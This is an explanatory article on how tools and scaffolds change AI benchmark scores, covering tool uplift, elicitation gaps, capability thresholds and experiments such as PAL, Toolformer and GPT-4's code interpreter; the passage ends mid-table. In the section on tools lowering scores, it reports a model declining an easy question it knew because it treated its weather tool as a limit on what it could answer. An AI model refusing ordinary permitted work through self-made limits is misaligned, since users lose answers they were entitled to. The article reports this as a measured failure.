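# Measuring an AI system's own capability when tools and scaffolds raise its score

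## What is being measured when a model is tested with tools?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers, universities and government institutes test these models by setting them tasks and counting successes. Many tests let the model use tools, which are outside programs, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, that it can call and whose output it reads. The same model can score very differently with and without tools. This matters because some developers and laws set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards or duties. Anyone who applies a threshold needs to know what the model's score measured.

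### One word problem, three ways of answering

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave school-level word problems to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and got answers from it in three ways. In one of their examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store, which leaves it with 74.

When a model is tested for an immediate answer, the prompt contains a few sample questions, each followed by a number, and then the new question. The model then produces a number and cannot write anything before it.

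When a model is prompted to answer with reasoning, the samples it is shown include the working, and it writes out its own working before answering. In an example from Gao and colleagues about loaves of bread, the model correctly adds 93 and 39, then calculates 200 − 132 − 6 and answers 62. The arithmetic is right, but the set-up is wrong because the model subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them.

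When the model answers by writing a program, each step in the samples is a line of Python with a readable variable name, and no sample states a final answer. The model writes similar lines for the bakery problem and stops. A Python interpreter then runs them, and its output is the answer. So the model reads the question, picks out the quantities and decides which to add and which to subtract, while the interpreter does the arithmetic. The interpreter returns 74 if the program adds the 6 loaves and 62 if it subtracts them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) says that errors in translating the problem into code "pass through unchecked".

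The interpreter does remove calculation errors. Gao and colleagues also swapped large numbers into the same kind of question. For a bag marked at $3,921,772.0722 with a 5% discount, the model's written reasoning correctly took 95% of the price, but its result was about $5,000 too high. One line of Python that follows the same plan gives $3,725,683.47.

### The tool-call loop

In that experiment, the interpreter ran once, after the model had finished, and the model never saw the result. Today, tool use is usually a loop in which the model sees the result of each tool call and can act on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that shares the old model's name. The software around the model, called its scaffold, writes the model's prompts, provides tools, manages the context and controls when the loop stops.

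Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold first builds the context from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a note on which files and network connections the agent can access, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this context to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

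At this point the model has only produced text in a format that the scaffold recognises, and nothing has happened on the computer. As *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "a proposal is not an executed action". The scaffold may check the request, refuse it or repair it. Here it runs the command, adds the request and the printed file to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model, which can now read the file and ask for an edit. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which Codex treats as the end of the turn.

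The scaffold resends the whole history each time it calls the model, so the context keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at one time, including the text it writes. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust this window. Codex therefore compacts long conversations by replacing the history with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length. If the list leaves out a failed attempt, the model may well repeat it.

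Guo and colleagues break the scaffold's work into six components, from the formatting of observations to the checking of results. For reading a test score, the settings that matter most are these:

- the prompts, including any worked examples and the descriptions of the tools;
- the tools, with their permissions and the form in which their output reaches the model;
- memory, meaning what stays in the context, what the scaffold condenses and what it saves to files for later;
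- retries after a failed call or a wrong answer;
- the budget of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), tool calls, time or money;
- the stopping rule, which may wait for the model's final message, for a passed check or for the end of the budget.

Some of these, such as retries, sound minor but can decide a result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. Three independent attempts will all succeed about 42% of the time, and at least one will succeed about 98% of the time. A test that keeps the best of three attempts will therefore make the agent look close to perfect.

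A scaffold can even determine the whole result of a test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) documents a case in which the scaffold made every decision critical to the outcome, including when to retry and what to submit. The submissions were byte-for-byte identical across all 21 pairs of models, and every model tied, so the scores contain no information about which model is better.

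Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges that the vocabulary is unsettled. Many engineers call a scaffold a "harness." Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which is the scaffold that lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, records the runs and grades them.

### Writing the score down

Write S(M, T, H) for the score that model M gets on a given set of tasks with tools T inside scaffold H. The three together, along with their settings and any safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, make up a system. Tool uplift is then a subtraction:

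tool uplift = S(M, T, H) − S(M, none, H)

with the same model, tasks and budget on both sides.

The subtraction is hard to carry out fairly because the result depends on how the model works without the tool. Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, when it wrote programs and an interpreter ran them. Gao and colleagues then kept the program-writing prompt almost unchanged but removed the interpreter, so the model had to work out the result of its own program. It solved 23.2%, a difference of 48.8 percentage points. But the same model solved 65.6% when it reasoned in ordinary text with no interpreter, which reduces the difference to 6.4 points. Both figures are correct. The larger one shows how much the program-writing method depends on its interpreter, and the smaller one shows how much a user gains over the model's best result without it. A scaffold built around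 a tool handicaps the model when the tool is removed, so a large uplift with H strictly fixed may partly reflect a weak no-tool baseline. An evaluator who wants to know what the tool adds to the model should also report the best no-tool result.

Few studies vary the model and the scaffold separately. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report gains over base models but rarely address directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold. Its test framework, Corral, therefore crosses models with scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks.

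Tool uplift is also different from the "uplift" in much writing on AI risk, which is the help an AI gives to a person. A human uplift study compares how well people do with an AI system and with only the resources available before it, such as internet search. A tool uplift experiment tests the model and measures how much the tool helps it. The two kinds of uplift can easily differ. For example, giving a model a calculator might greatly raise its arithmetic score without helping a user who already owns one.

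H remains even when T is none. A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, yield only probabilities for the next token. To get an answer, somebody must choose a prompt, a method of picking tokens and a limit on how long the model may reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions that needs no tools. The instructions differed in all four, and the default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average score varied between 74% and 80%, which is within the range expected from chance on so short a test.

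A "bare model" is the trained weights, prompted and sampled, with no outside program to call. It may still reason in text, so its score depends on settings such as the reasoning limit. In the older experiment on word problems, letting Codex reason in text raised its score from 19.7% to 65.6% without any tools. Epoch AI reports that the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and that several hosting companies set a lower cap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts the reasoning setting as part of the model, so it treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. Others could count the setting as part of H. Either choice works if both sides of a comparison follow the same rule.

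### Three questions for one number

A reader may want to use the score to answer any of three questions: what the weights do unaided, what a shipped product does, or what someone could obtain from the model with effort. These questions call for different experiments. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

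S(M, none, H), with a plain prompt and a stated reasoning limit, measures what the weights do unaided. A common substitute is to give every model the same scaffold and tools. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), for instance, gives all models the same prompt, simulated user and judge, so that differences between scores can be attributed to the model. This is a sound way to compare models, but because all of them have tools, it ranks how well each one works with that particular set rather than measuring the bare models.

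A shipped product's performance is S(M, T, H) with the tools and scaffold that customers get and with the safeguards on. A product that refuses a request fails the task even when the underlying model could do it. The result also goes out of date quickly. *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoided commercial scaffolds because they change between releases and nobody can reproduce a score after an update.

The score someone could obtain with effort is the highest value of S(M, T, H) over all the tools and scaffolds that a person with a given amount of skill, time and money could put around the model. Further training may also count, in which case M changes too. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. A test tries only some of the possible set-ups, so a carefully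 measured score is a lower bound on the highest value. The measured score can be too high if an evaluator carelessly tunes prompts on the scored questions, because the prompts will fit those particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final run.

These aims conflict. Using identical prompts makes models easier to compare, but if the prompt suits a model badly, the result is little evidence of what that model could do with a better one. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to measure how far the frontier has moved.

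Hardy and colleagues put numbers on the cost of using one set of results for two purposes. They analysed 22 benchmarks of agents, meaning models that act through scaffolds, and computed a reliability coefficient for the rankings:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and what counts as signal depends on the question. If a scaffold suits one model especially well, that should count as signal for someone choosing a product, who gets both the model and the scaffold, but as noise for someone ranking the models themselves. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A leaderboard can thus be excellent evidence about which package to buy but weak evidence about which model is stronger. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise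 the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks included too few scaffolds.

The choice of which score to use becomes unavoidable when a rule sets a capability threshold, because the score must then give a yes or a no. Suppose a rule imposes duties on models that score above 50% on a set of hacking tasks. Suppose also that a model scores 30% on its own, 45% as a product with its safeguards on, and 65% after a skilled team has spent a month building tools for it. Only the third score is above the threshold. The rule has to specify which score counts, because more precise testing would not settle whether the duties apply.

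A rule that sets its capability threshold for the bare model ignores whatever tools add. If the threshold applies to the product, a software update can push the product over it without any new training, and a new filter can bring it back under without changing the weights. A threshold for what someone could obtain with effort comes closest to what a determined attacker might do, but the rule must then specify how much effort, by whom and with which tools. Even then, a developer whose model scores just under the threshold has not shown that a better team's result would also stay under it.

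## How much do code execution and search add to a score?

Tools have raised a model's score by almost 40 percentage points on some tasks, barely raised it on others, and lowered it on a few. The best evidence comes from experiments that test the same model with and without the tool. The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their absolute scores are out of date, but they isolated the tool's effect more carefully than the 2026 score tables discussed below.

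### Harder numbers in the same questions

A Python interpreter added a modest 6.4 points to Codex's score on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy. About half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-HARD, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

| How Codex answered | GSM8K | GSM-HARD |
|---|---|---|
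| Immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| After reasoning in text | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| With a program and an interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

When the numbers in the questions are made larger, the gain from code execution over written reasoning rises from 6.4 to 38.1 points, although the questions call for the same steps. Large numbers might have led the model to choose the wrong steps as well as make arithmetic errors, so Gao and colleagues compared its written reasoning on 25 questions in both versions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, which suggests that arithmetic errors are the main reason the gain grew. Showing Codex worked examples with large numbers raised its written-reasoning score only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

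GSM-HARD slightly favours the program method. Where Codex's program had solved the original question, the researchers ran that program with the large number and used its output as the correct answer. A program that had reached the original answer through a lucky mistake would therefore be marked right again. The researchers checked 25 programs by hand and found no such mistake, so the bias is probably small. GSM-HARD tests arithmetic well, but it is a poor imitation of problems people need to solve because the new numbers make some questions absurd. For example, one bumper-car rink has 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red.

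### Taking away the interpreter, or the steps

Writing Python programs helped Codex very little on GSM8K when no interpreter ran them. Codex solved 23.2% of the problems when it had to work out the programs' output itself, only 3.5 points more than when it answered immediately with no working.

The fall from 72.0% to 23.2% combines the loss of the interpreter with the loss of any space to calculate. When a model reasons in writing, it calculates each intermediate result as it goes and can read it back later. A line of code such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` leaves the value uncalculated, and Codex had to state the final number straight after the last line, with no room to work through the sums first.

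Another variant kept the interpreter and removed the steps. Codex wrote a single expression, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, and the interpreter evaluated it. This solved 47.8% of the problems. Compared with the 19.7% for immediate answers, the steps alone added 3.5 points, the interpreter alone added 28.1, and the two together added 52.3. The separate gains sum to 31.6, so the remaining 20.7 points appear only when the model has both. Crediting those points to the tool or to the model's way of working requires choosing a rule for sharing them.

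Variable names also affect the score. When the examples in the prompt used single letters instead of names like `bagel_cost`, the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that Codex reached with written reasoning in that comparison. A Python interpreter runs both kinds of program the same way, so the 12.8-point drop came from the model writing worse programs.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly the same method, along with a middle case in which Codex reasoned in text and a calculator then corrected the equations it had written. On GSM8K, the calculator raised the score from 63.1% to 65.4%, while having Codex write full programs raised it to 71.6%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, full programs added 8.8 points and the calculator did not change the score.

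Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain only part of the gain. A program can also repeat a step 50 times in a few lines, or pass a cubic equation to SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically. However, Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's poor result mainly to the rigid way they fitted its results back into the text, so the 2.3 points on GSM8K probably underestimate how much accurate arithmetic adds to the score.

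The paper also tested GPT-4, a much stronger model. On FinQA, which asks questions about companies' financial reports, programs raised its score from 58.2% to 74.0%. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, they raised it from 97.0% to 97.4%. No tool could have added more than 3 points to GPT-4's score on SVAMP. Many older tests now have this problem, and a small gain on a test where the model scores close to 100% unaided is little evidence that the tool is weak.

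### The same weights with the calls disabled

These experiments compare two prompts as well as two tool settings, because a model needs different examples to write a program than to reason in text. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues came closer to changing only whether the model could use tools. They further trained GPT-J, a small open model, on ordinary text with added calls to tools such as a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine. They then tested the resulting model, Toolformer, with the same weights and questions under two settings. It could call tools freely in the first, and in the second they prevented calls by setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero.

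The calculator greatly raised Toolformer's scores on school word problems. On the ASDiv set, it scored 14.8% with calls disabled and 40.4% with calls enabled. On two similar sets, its score rose from 6.3% to 29.4% and from 15.0% to 44.0%.

Even with its calculator disabled, Toolformer scored about twice as high on ASDiv as the original GPT-J, which scored only 7.5%. The researchers suspect that Toolformer picked up some arithmetic from the many tool calls and results in its training text. Someone who compared Toolformer with the original GPT-J would attribute 32.9 points to the calculator, but switching it off lowers the score by only 25.6 points.

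Training can also lower a score. On questions in German about an English passage, GPT-J scored 16.5%, Toolformer with tool calls disabled scored 11.9%, and Toolformer with a translation tool scored 13.5%. The tool added 1.6 points, but Toolformer still scored below GPT-J, the model it was trained from.

Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four smaller models and found that tools started to help only at around 775 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Below that size, scores were similar with and without tools, except that search helped somewhat. Gao and colleagues saw a related pattern on GSM8K in three successive OpenAI text models:

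| Model | Reasoning in text | Program and interpreter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9% | 65.8% | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3% | 69.8% | +4.5 |

The oldest model wrote such poor programs that it did better without the tool. The second could program but still made many mistakes when reasoning in text, so it gained a lot. The third was better at reasoning in text and had less to gain. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show that a tool's effect on one model's score may differ in size, or even direction, for its successor.

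### GPT-4 and competition mathematics

In 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could write code, run it, read the output and continue. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this version on MATH, a set of problems much harder than GSM8K. The version with code execution solved 69.7% of the problems, compared with 42.2% for plain GPT-4.

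The 27.5-point difference between the two scores does not isolate the interpreter's effect. Zhou and colleagues describe the code version as an improved GPT-4, so the model may have changed along with the tool. The baseline is also low, since plain GPT-4 reached 50.4% when prompted to reason step by step.

A better comparison used the code version of the model throughout and changed only the instructions. Allowing one block of code instead of none added 6.9 points. With no limit, the model ran code several times per problem, often in short pieces, and rewrote its solution when the output was an error or looked implausible. This raised the score again, with the clearest gains on the hardest problems. The tool therefore added more than 6.9 points to this model's score, but we can't tell how much more from the 27.5-point difference.

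The researchers also asked the model to check its answers. The score fell from 69.7% to 69.3% when the model checked them in text, but rose to 73.5% when it checked them by running code. Running code gave the model a result it had not produced itself, whereas rereading its own argument apparently did not help it find mistakes.

Answers confirmed by the model's own code can still be wrong. About 96% of them were right, but in the other 4% or so, the code ran correctly while checking the wrong thing. A user who trusts the interpreter would accept those wrong answers.

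On GSM8K, the code version scored 92.9%, while GPT-4 with worked examples and no code scored 92.0%. The two results come from different prompts and models, so the 0.9-point difference is not an exact measure of the interpreter's contribution. It is consistent with the pattern that code adds little on problems the model can already solve.

### Search on factual questions

A calculator saves a model from a mistake, while a search engine can supply a fact that the model never learned. One might expect search to add more. In *Toolformer* it added less:

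| Factual question set | Calls disabled | Wikipedia search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 18.9% | 26.3% | +7.4 |
| Natural Questions | 12.6% | 17.7% | +5.1 |
| TriviaQA | 46.7% | 48.8% | +2.1 |

GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, beat these scores without any tools, reaching 65.9% on TriviaQA. But the smaller model's search was primitive. It could send only one query per question and could not rephrase a bad query or look through several results. The search engine also often returned text that had little to do with the query. A current model that can search, read a page and search again might gain far more than this small 2023 model did.

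Toolformer did better on a different set of factual statements when it could call a question-answering tool, with its score on one part of the set rising from 34.9% to 53.5%. The tool was itself a language model that looked up documents and had been trained to answer questions. Most of the added knowledge came from this second model, so the gain is a poor guide to what GPT-J could do with a search engine.

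For current models, the most common paired scores, with and without tools, come from Humanity's Last Exam. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, mostly at doctoral level. Its creators required questions that a quick internet search could not answer, and they rejected any that the models of the time got right.

The *Humanity's Last Exam* page in an online rendering of Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at maximum reasoning effort as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, a gain of 17.3 points.

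DeepSeek's model started from a lower score and had more room to improve, so its larger gain doesn't show that it is more than twice as good at using tools. DeepSeek also doesn't describe the tools behind its figures. Anthropic's set-up is better documented. Claude could search the web, fetch pages, run code and call tools from within its programs. The scaffold also condensed the context every 50,000 tokens and let the model continue up to 3 million tokens in total. Some of the 7.9-point gain may come from code or from the longer run, and comparing the two scores cannot separate these effects from the effect of search. Anthropic also blocked sites known to discuss the exam, because a model with web access might find the answers there.

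Scores both with and without tools are not always available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but gives no score without them. For ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a computer screen, it gives only a score without tools, 92.7%. Readers cannot calculate the uplift from tools on either test from these figures. OpenAI also reports the best score across levels of reasoning effort, so a no-tool score from another source would be comparable only if it came from the same procedure.

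### When an available tool lowers the score

Giving a model a tool does not guarantee that it uses the tool well. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested recent models on GSM8K. Each model answered every question eight times without tools and eight times with the option to use them. They classed a question as simple for a model if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts without tools, and as complex otherwise.

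| Model | Simple, no tools | Simple, tools | Complex, no tools | Complex, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 23.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 39.4% | 23.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the models lost accuracy on simple questions and gained on complex ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, lost heavily on both.

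Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions by the same attempts that supply the no-tool score, which exaggerates both the losses and the gains. Suppose a model's true success rate on a question is 60%, but it happens to get the question right in all eight attempts. The question enters the simple group with a score of 100%, and a second round would probably lower that score even if nothing had changed. Scores on complex questions would tend to rise for the same reason.

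A second analysis largely avoids the problem because the researchers drew 1,024 no-tool answers to each question, so luck had very little influence on how they sorted the questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still did worse with tools on questions it solved more than about 80% of the time without them. It gained most on questions it solved between 20% and 40% of the time. So the harm on easy questions seems real, though the size shown in the table is uncertain.

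The models were also bad at choosing when to call a tool. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions that it answered correctly more than 90% of the time unaided, and it often made no call on questions that it nearly always got wrong. Training may be partly responsible, because rewarding a model only for a correct final answer does not penalize needless calls. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded efficiency, a model with 7 billion parameters made 66.7% fewer calls at about the same accuracy.

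They attribute the lost accuracy to the extra text that unnecessary tool calls add to the context. This probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 made only about one call per ten simple questions, so more than 40% of those calls would have had to spoil an otherwise correct answer to account for its 4.3-point loss.

A tool may also lower a score without being called. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject that could not answer them. For example, a model might have a tool for definite integrals and face a question about an indefinite one. Across the six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

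Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4% with a tool available, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly named the anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it had a weather tool. The model still had the knowledge but treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it should answer. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised the score to 64.4%.

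Two of the six models hardly changed. GPT-OSS 20B went from 95.8% to 94.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 99.6% to 100%. Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per condition and used another Gemini model as the grader, but a drop of 76 points is far too large for grading errors to explain. A more important limit is that they chose questions for which the tool was useless, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The models they tested are also mostly from 2025. Still, the results show that the score with tools isn't always higher, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to run the test both with and without them.

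### Which tasks gain most

Scores rise most on tasks where the model can describe what to do but carries it out unreliably. Long calculations are one example, and tasks that require exact counting gain nearly as much. Gao and colleagues gave Codex lists of household objects and asked questions such as how many were vegetables. The model still had to identify the vegetables, and the interpreter only added up the quantities, but the score rose by 23.7 points.

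Missing information can lower a score as much as faulty execution. A model can't work out what day of the week it was 30 days ago without knowing today's date. A calendar tool that only returned the date raised Toolformer's score on such questions by 21.4 points. The table compares the same model with and without a tool, but the prompts and training differ between rows, so small differences in rank mean little.

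| Task | Model | Without tool | With tool | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with a very large number | Codex | 23.1% | 61.2% | +38.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| Questions on financial reports | Codex | 40.4% | 64.5% | +24.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Counting objects of one kind | Codex | 73.0% | 96.7% | +23.7 | Gao and colleagues |
| Repeating words to a set pattern | Codex | 68.8% | 90.6% | +21.8 | Gao and colleagues |
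| Questions that depend on today's date | Toolformer | 5.9% | 27.3% | +21.4 | *Toolformer* |
| Questions about a table of penguins | Codex | 79.2% | 93.3% | +14.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| One-step word problems | Codex | 91.9% | 94.6% | +2.7 | Gao and colleagues |

The pattern also holds within a single test. Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA algebra questions by type and found that programs raised scores most on equations, repeated steps, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics, and did about as well as written reasoning on geometry, probability and plain arithmetic. The arithmetic result is consistent with GSM-HARD because Codex could already do much of the arithmetic with small numbers.

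More attempts can replace part of what a tool adds. When Gao and colleagues let Codex answer each GSM8K question 40 times and took the most common answer, written reasoning reached 78.0% and programs reached 80.4%, a gap of 2.4 points compared with 6.4 with one attempt. Arithmetic mistakes tend to differ between attempts, so taking the most common answer removes many of them without an interpreter.

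Voting and an interpreter do little for a model that consistently misreads the question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that Codex, with an interpreter, gave to numerical questions about financial tables and text. Almost all of the errors were in the programs Codex wrote. In 47% of the wrong answers the program used a wrong value from the report, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in another 15% both were wrong.

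## Why can the same model do more with a tool?

Giving a model a tool does not change its weights, so any rise in its score has to come from work the tool does for the model or information the tool supplies. This can happen in several ways, some of which matter less once a model can reason at length or try a problem many times.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance that all 50 steps are right is

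0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. With 200 steps it falls to 13%. To get through 50 steps correctly nine times out of ten, the model would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each one.

If the model writes a correct program instead, the interpreter carries out the 50 steps without slips, so success depends only on whether the model formulates the problem correctly. If it does so 90% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time with the interpreter and 0.9 × 0.605, or about 54%, of the time without it. The tool uplift is 36 points, although the model understands the problem equally well in both cases. On a five-step task, the same model would gain only about 4 points.

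Multiplying the probabilities works if each step is 99% accurate given that all the earlier ones were right, which is a weaker condition than mistakes being independent and equally likely at every step. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which raises the share of problems finished correctly. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and is 98% accurate per step on the rest, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it finishes 68% of the problems correctly. A model that notices and repairs mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts. However, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes a recurring pattern in which later steps stay consistent with an early error and reinforce it, so repair is far from certain.

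### How much a transformer can compute before it answers

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so one pass can do a lot of arithmetic but only a bounded number of operations in sequence, however long the problem is. Writing text allows more operations in sequence because each new token starts another pass, which can build on what the model has already written.

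*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before it answers. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC0, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
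| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, and possibly more |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | With any polynomial allowed, exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. For example, one with five states can follow a ball hidden under one of five cups through a list of shuffles. A transformer can do this for lists of every length if it writes down the ball's position after each shuffle, but not if it answers immediately.

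The limits on immediate answers depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe, and on the assumption that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that simulates one step of a general computer with each token. Their design uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text, and a slightly modified normalisation step. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The limits hold for any weights, but they concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large trained model might still answer every question on a particular test.

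These theorems help explain why an interpreter added so much to Codex when the model had no room for written working. The interpreter supplied sequential steps that a single pass lacks. A model that can reason at length already has such steps, so the theorems give no reason to expect an interpreter to let it solve a new class of problems. Any gains from the interpreter have to come from greater accuracy, less computation or new information.

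### Adding memory

A model's written reasoning has to fit in its context window. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that this limit makes a deterministic model equivalent to a finite automaton, because only finitely many texts fit in the window and each always produces the same output.

Schuurmans then connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory that stores pieces of text under names. The memory holds prompts that together contain the rules of a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm if it has unlimited memory. In each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from memory, inserts any stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt, and the program saves these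 in memory. Checking that the model answered each of a finite set of prompts correctly was enough to show that the model plus the memory could in principle run any algorithm, with the model's weights unchanged.

This result assumes unlimited memory and time, and outputs that never vary. Schuurmans wrote the prompts and the model only had to evaluate simple if-then statements, so the experiment is not evidence that the model could devise an algorithm itself.

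Another weakness is that the external program did some of the computing, as Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) acknowledge in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They removed the program and showed that gemini-1.5-pro-001 could correctly apply all 2,027 rules of another universal system. In their set-up, the model's output goes to the end of a growing string, and the context window moves along it. The string serves as the external memory, and whether it belongs to the model depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

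In theory, a tool with limited memory adds less than one with unlimited memory. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, studied models that carry a fixed-size internal state from one token to the next. They proved that such a model can replace any tool with M possible memory states by adding about log₂ M bits to its own state. Replacing a calculator that stores one ten-digit number would take about 34 bits. Only a tool with unlimited memory makes the system universal. Real computers have finite memory too, so in practice external storage helps because it is large and cheap. The researchers note that their results do not concern what models learn or how well they perform.

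### What fits within a token budget

A model that could in principle work something out in text may still reach its token limit before it finishes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) formalizes this argument by comparing the solutions a model can produce with and without a tool.

Their first theorem concerns solutions that a model produces with more than some very small probability. A model with a tool can always choose not to call it, so it can write anything that the text-only model can. To show that it can also produce more, Lin and Xu imagine a box that returns a random but fixed string of m bits for each input. The model with the tool gets the string in one call, while the text-only model has to guess it:

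P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2^(−m)

For a 20-bit string, the factor is already about one in a million. The argument applies to information a model cannot derive, and Lin and Xu extend it informally to web search. It does not cover ordinary calculation, because the text-only model can work out the answer instead of guessing.

Their second theorem does cover calculation. A program can check ten million numbers with a loop of a few dozen tokens, but a model working in text has to write something about every number. Because the written working grows with the problem while the program stays the same length, for any token budget there is a problem size beyond which only the program fits. The budget counts everything the model reads and writes, including the tool's output, but not the steps the interpreter carries out internally.

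This theorem counts strategies, but a model that loses one strategy may still reach the answer with another. For example, adding up the first ten million whole numbers one by one would take far too much text, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum in a line. Both theorems also assume that a model can ignore its tool whenever using it would make the result worse. In tests by Zeng and colleagues and by Paturi and colleagues, many models failed to do this.

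Lin and Xu tested the idea on Qwen3-8B. They trained one version to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and compared it with the original model working in text. AIME is an American school competition, and Omni-MATH-512 is a selection of 512 very hard problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right.

| Problem set | Text, 1 attempt | Interpreter, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Interpreter, 256 attempts |
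|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
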